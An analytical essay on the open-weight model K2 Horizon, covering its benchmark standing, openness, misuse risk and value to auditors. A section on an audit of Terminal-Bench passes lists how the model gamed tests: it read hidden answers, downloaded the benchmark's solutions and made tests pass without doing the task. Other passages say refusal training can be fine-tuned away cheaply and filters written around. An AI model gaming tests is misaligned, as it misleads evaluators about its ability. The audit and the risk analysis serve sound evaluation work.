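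On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, 60 percent of which consists of tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its weights were not yet out. No model whose weights were already available scored above 32, so K2 Horizon scored at most 32 if the company tested it.

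The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 12 points in version 5, up from 3 in the previous version. This could mean that public tests had overstated the ability of open-weight models, for instance because their training data contained similar questions. But the new tests are also more demanding in research science, where open-weight models are weak. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent on scientific work in a terminal, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. Artificial Analysis now gives science a quarter of the total weight. This probably lowers K2 Horizon's score too, because the K2 Team names expert-level science as the flagship's main weakness.

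The company has a separate Progress Index, with a continuous scale, for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used it to measure how far open-weight models trailed the best public closed ones. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. K2 Horizon had trailed Kimi K3 in September, and by December it was also competing with these newer models.

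### The K2 Team's own comparisons

In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team compared K2 Horizon's flagship model with four other open-weight models: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. The flagship ranked first of the five on two benchmarks and second on eight. The team concludes from this that it was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most agentic and coding benchmarks at the time of its release.

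That conclusion depends on which rivals the team chose. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are missing, and Qwen3.8 27B appears only in the table for K2 Horizon's 32B model. Putting its scores next to the flagship's gives a less flattering result:

| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 375B | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-5.2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 48.0 | 34.6 | 14.2 | 37.3 |
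| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 53.9 | 80.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 44.7 | 50.5 | 39.9 | 53.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0 | 33.9 | 41.1 | 28.4 | 41.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 76.0 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 23.0 | 15.6 | 24.3 | 22.6 | 40.1 |
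| AA-Omniscience, wrong answers avoided | 74.7 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 60.6 |

Qwen3.8 27B did better on six of the nine measures. The K2 Team also describes the flagship as approaching "closed frontier models" on agentic tasks. The flagship beat Claude Sonnet 5 on MCPMark, a test of tool use, and GPT-5.6 Luna on the banking test. But the three closed models in the comparison do not include Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1, which led the Artificial Analysis index at the time.

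Nemotron 3 Ultra is a better comparison for testing Xing's claim, because Nvidia also publishes much of its training data and code. K2 Horizon's flagship beat it on all 17 measures for which the K2 Team gives both scores, with fewer than half as many active parameters. The flagship may well have been the strongest model in September among large models whose developers publish much more than weights.

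The small models did better against competing models. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well a model fixes real software bugs, the 7B scored 72.4 and the slightly larger Qwen3.5 9B scored 50.8. The 3.7B scored 65.6, against 41.2 for Qwen3.5 4B. The 0.9B beat Qwen3.5 2B, a model twice its size, on mathematics and programming, but was far behind it on science questions. The 32B's poor results against the newer Qwen3.8 27B suggest that newer small Qwen models could narrow or reverse these leads.

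The K2 Team also built a new test, MathErrataBench, and used it to compare the flagship with more recent rivals. The models had to find mathematical errors in 200 preprints, and the papers' authors had later corrected most of these errors themselves. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 percent of the 717 known errors, GLM-5.3 found 51.5, Kimi K3 found 48.8 and K2 Horizon found 35.7. The scoring doesn't penalise false alarms, which favours models that report many errors. The result is still useful because the team published it even though its model came eighth out of eleven on its own benchmark.

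Whether K2 Horizon is "competitive" depends on which models it is compared with. It was close to good open-weight models of September and ahead of some much larger ones, but not among the leading open or closed models.

### The reward-hacking audit

Benchmark scores can also overstate ability if a model passes by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The flagship passed 500 of 712 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the K2 Team's review flagged 24 of those passes. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, could compare each attempt with a reference solution and the test output.

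The flagged attempts fell into five groups:

| What the model did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's setup files | 8 |
| Copied a fix from the public project on which the task was based | 5 |
| Used correct results that other files in the task gave away | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Made the tests pass without doing the task | 2 |

Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2 to 66.9 percent (476 of 712). The flagship would still rank second among the five open-weight models in the team's comparison, but its lead over MiniMax M3 would shrink from 5.0 points to 1.7. This adjusted comparison is also unfair, because the team did not audit the other models. If cheating was as common in their runs, their scores would fall by about as much.

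The corrected score is an estimate, because the judge may have missed some cases and a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without one. Some of the flagged behaviour is also milder than "hacking" suggests. When trying to repair a fault in the OCaml programming language, for example, the model looked up the published fix, as a human programmer might.

A model tested without internet access can't download answers, though it may still find answers left in the task's own files. The K2 Team ran two coding benchmarks this way. Among the open-weight models, the flagship came first on one, a set of questions about a body of code (48.4 percent), and fourth of five on the other, SWE-bench Pro (42.6 percent). It therefore still looks like a capable coding model despite the audit, but the audit is a good reason not to read much into a lead of two or three points.

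### What one public laboratory can show

K2 Horizon shows that openness and competitiveness are compatible, if openness allows for missing later-stage data and competitiveness allows for performance below the leading models. It provides little evidence of how much openness reduces performance, because there is no comparison with the same models trained in secret by the same laboratory.

Full release could reduce a developer's revenue. IFM belongs to a publicly funded university and doesn't depend on selling access to its models. Artificial Analysis listed the flagship at a price of zero in October, from a single provider. But a company that finances its next model from sales of the current one would be giving rivals a free substitute and instructions for making more. Repeating the pre-training might cost only a few million dollars, so the head start that secrecy protects could be worth far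 more than the computation.

Some companies can still release a great deal because they earn their money from other products. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to train and run models, so free models and data increase demand for its chips. A company whose main product is the model doesn't get this benefit. K2 Horizon doesn't show whether such a company could publish as much, and a regulator considering whether to require it would need evidence from commercial developers.

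IFM's success also depended on companies that publish less than it does. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen generated most of IFM's synthetic pre-training text, and DeepSeek and Kimi models supplied much of the fine-tuning data. A laboratory that trains on the output of other developers' models can approach their performance more cheaply than it could alone. It is less clear that fully open laboratories could have reached the same level if every developer had been fully open.

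### What a misuser gains beyond the weights

The main safety objection to open models applies to the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train that behaviour away. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this in 2023 to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large panel under Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, adds that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can change or withdraw it.

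For K2 Horizon, this risk was present from launch day, when people could download the weights but little else. The question is what the later material added. It gives a misuser four things:

- **Earlier checkpoints.** Some may refuse less, because they come from before most of the training that teaches a model to refuse. But they are also less capable, and removing refusals from the finished model is cheap.
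- **Training code.** The reinforcement learning system would help someone train a model for a harmful specialty. Much of it connects programs that were already public, and the user would still need tasks, a way to score them and a lot of hardware.
- **Data.** Dangerous facts in the web text were mostly on the web already. The more specific risks are to privacy, since the corpus puts personal details that escaped the filters in one searchable place, and to future models. Someone who knows how a developer filters web pages could write harmful text that passes the filter.
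- **The recipe.** An organisation with millions of dollars could train its own model without any safeguards. Few such organisations would lack other options, such as adapting a stronger open-weight model.

So a small group with little money gains almost nothing from the extra material, while a well-funded one gains more but needs it less.

Nick Bostrom made a stronger case against publishing methods in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that even without criminal misuse, sharing methods keeps more developers close to the front, and a leader with a smaller advantage has less time to spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. The argument applies more to releasing code and training recipes than to releasing the weights of a model that is already behind. It has limited force against the release of K2 Horizon, which did not lead the field, and much more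 against a frontier laboratory publishing methods that are still secret.

A common reply to the objections is that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. By this test K2 Horizon adds little, because in September someone who wanted a capable model without safeguards could have adapted Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8 27B instead. But each new model can look harmless next to the previous one while the total danger keeps growing, so the test works best alongside an absolute limit on what a released model may be able to do.

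### What IFM's safety tests leave out

OpenAI applied something like such a limit to GPT-OSS, K2 Horizon's main teacher. Before its release, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its threshold for high risk, and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology.

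IFM's safety evaluation covers chat and agentic work. In the agentic part, the flagship gave at least some usable help in about two fifths of the harmful tasks, which is a poor result for a model meant to work as an agent. It also weakens the worry that people will use the checkpoints to get a compliant model, since they would often not need an earlier version or any fine-tuning.

The tests measure how the models behave as IFM released them. They do not show how dangerous the models could become after hostile fine-tuning, and they leave out the intermediate checkpoints, which a full release adds. Even a high refusal rate would have left both risks unmeasured. A developer planning a similar release should test the most capable version a determined user could make, and check whether any published checkpoint is both capable and unusually likely to comply with harmful requests.

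### What defenders and auditors gain

The extra material is more useful to people who study safety, because they often need to know why a model behaves as it does. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send a model questions will miss serious faults. They wanted auditors to have the weights and what they called "outside-the-box" access, to materials such as the training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. With these, an auditor can search for private information or planted text and check the developer's account of how it trained the model.

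A developer could allow audits without a public release by letting a few trusted institutions inspect everything under a confidentiality agreement, which would avoid most of the risks above. But the developer, or whoever appoints the auditors, would then decide which questions people may investigate. Many of the findings about data filtering and the sources of misalignment came from researchers who built on open models without asking a company for permission.

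Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broader case for openness in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that attempts to restrict AI to a few groups are fragile, because the knowledge to build it spreads and a single failure can undo the whole defence. They would rather make society resilient by enabling many groups to find weaknesses and build protections. Their argument is most convincing where defenders can act on what they learn, for example by fixing vulnerable software, and less so for harms that are much easier to cause than to prevent.

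Outside researchers have yet to demonstrate these benefits with K2 Horizon, and the missing data limit them. For safety, IFM's choice to publish pipelines instead of the mid-training and fine-tuning text is a poor compromise. Someone trying to give another model the same abilities can generate similar text that works nearly as well as the original, but an auditor tracing where the flagship learned to cheat on a test or help with a harmful task needs the original text.

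Once the weights are public, the case for also publishing the data, code and checkpoints is therefore stronger than the case against for a model below the frontier, such as K2 Horizon. Full release would be harder to justify for a frontier model. As an open developer approaches the performance Xing wants, it can rely less on the defence that stronger models are already available, and its methods would be more useful to a well-funded misuser or a careless rival.
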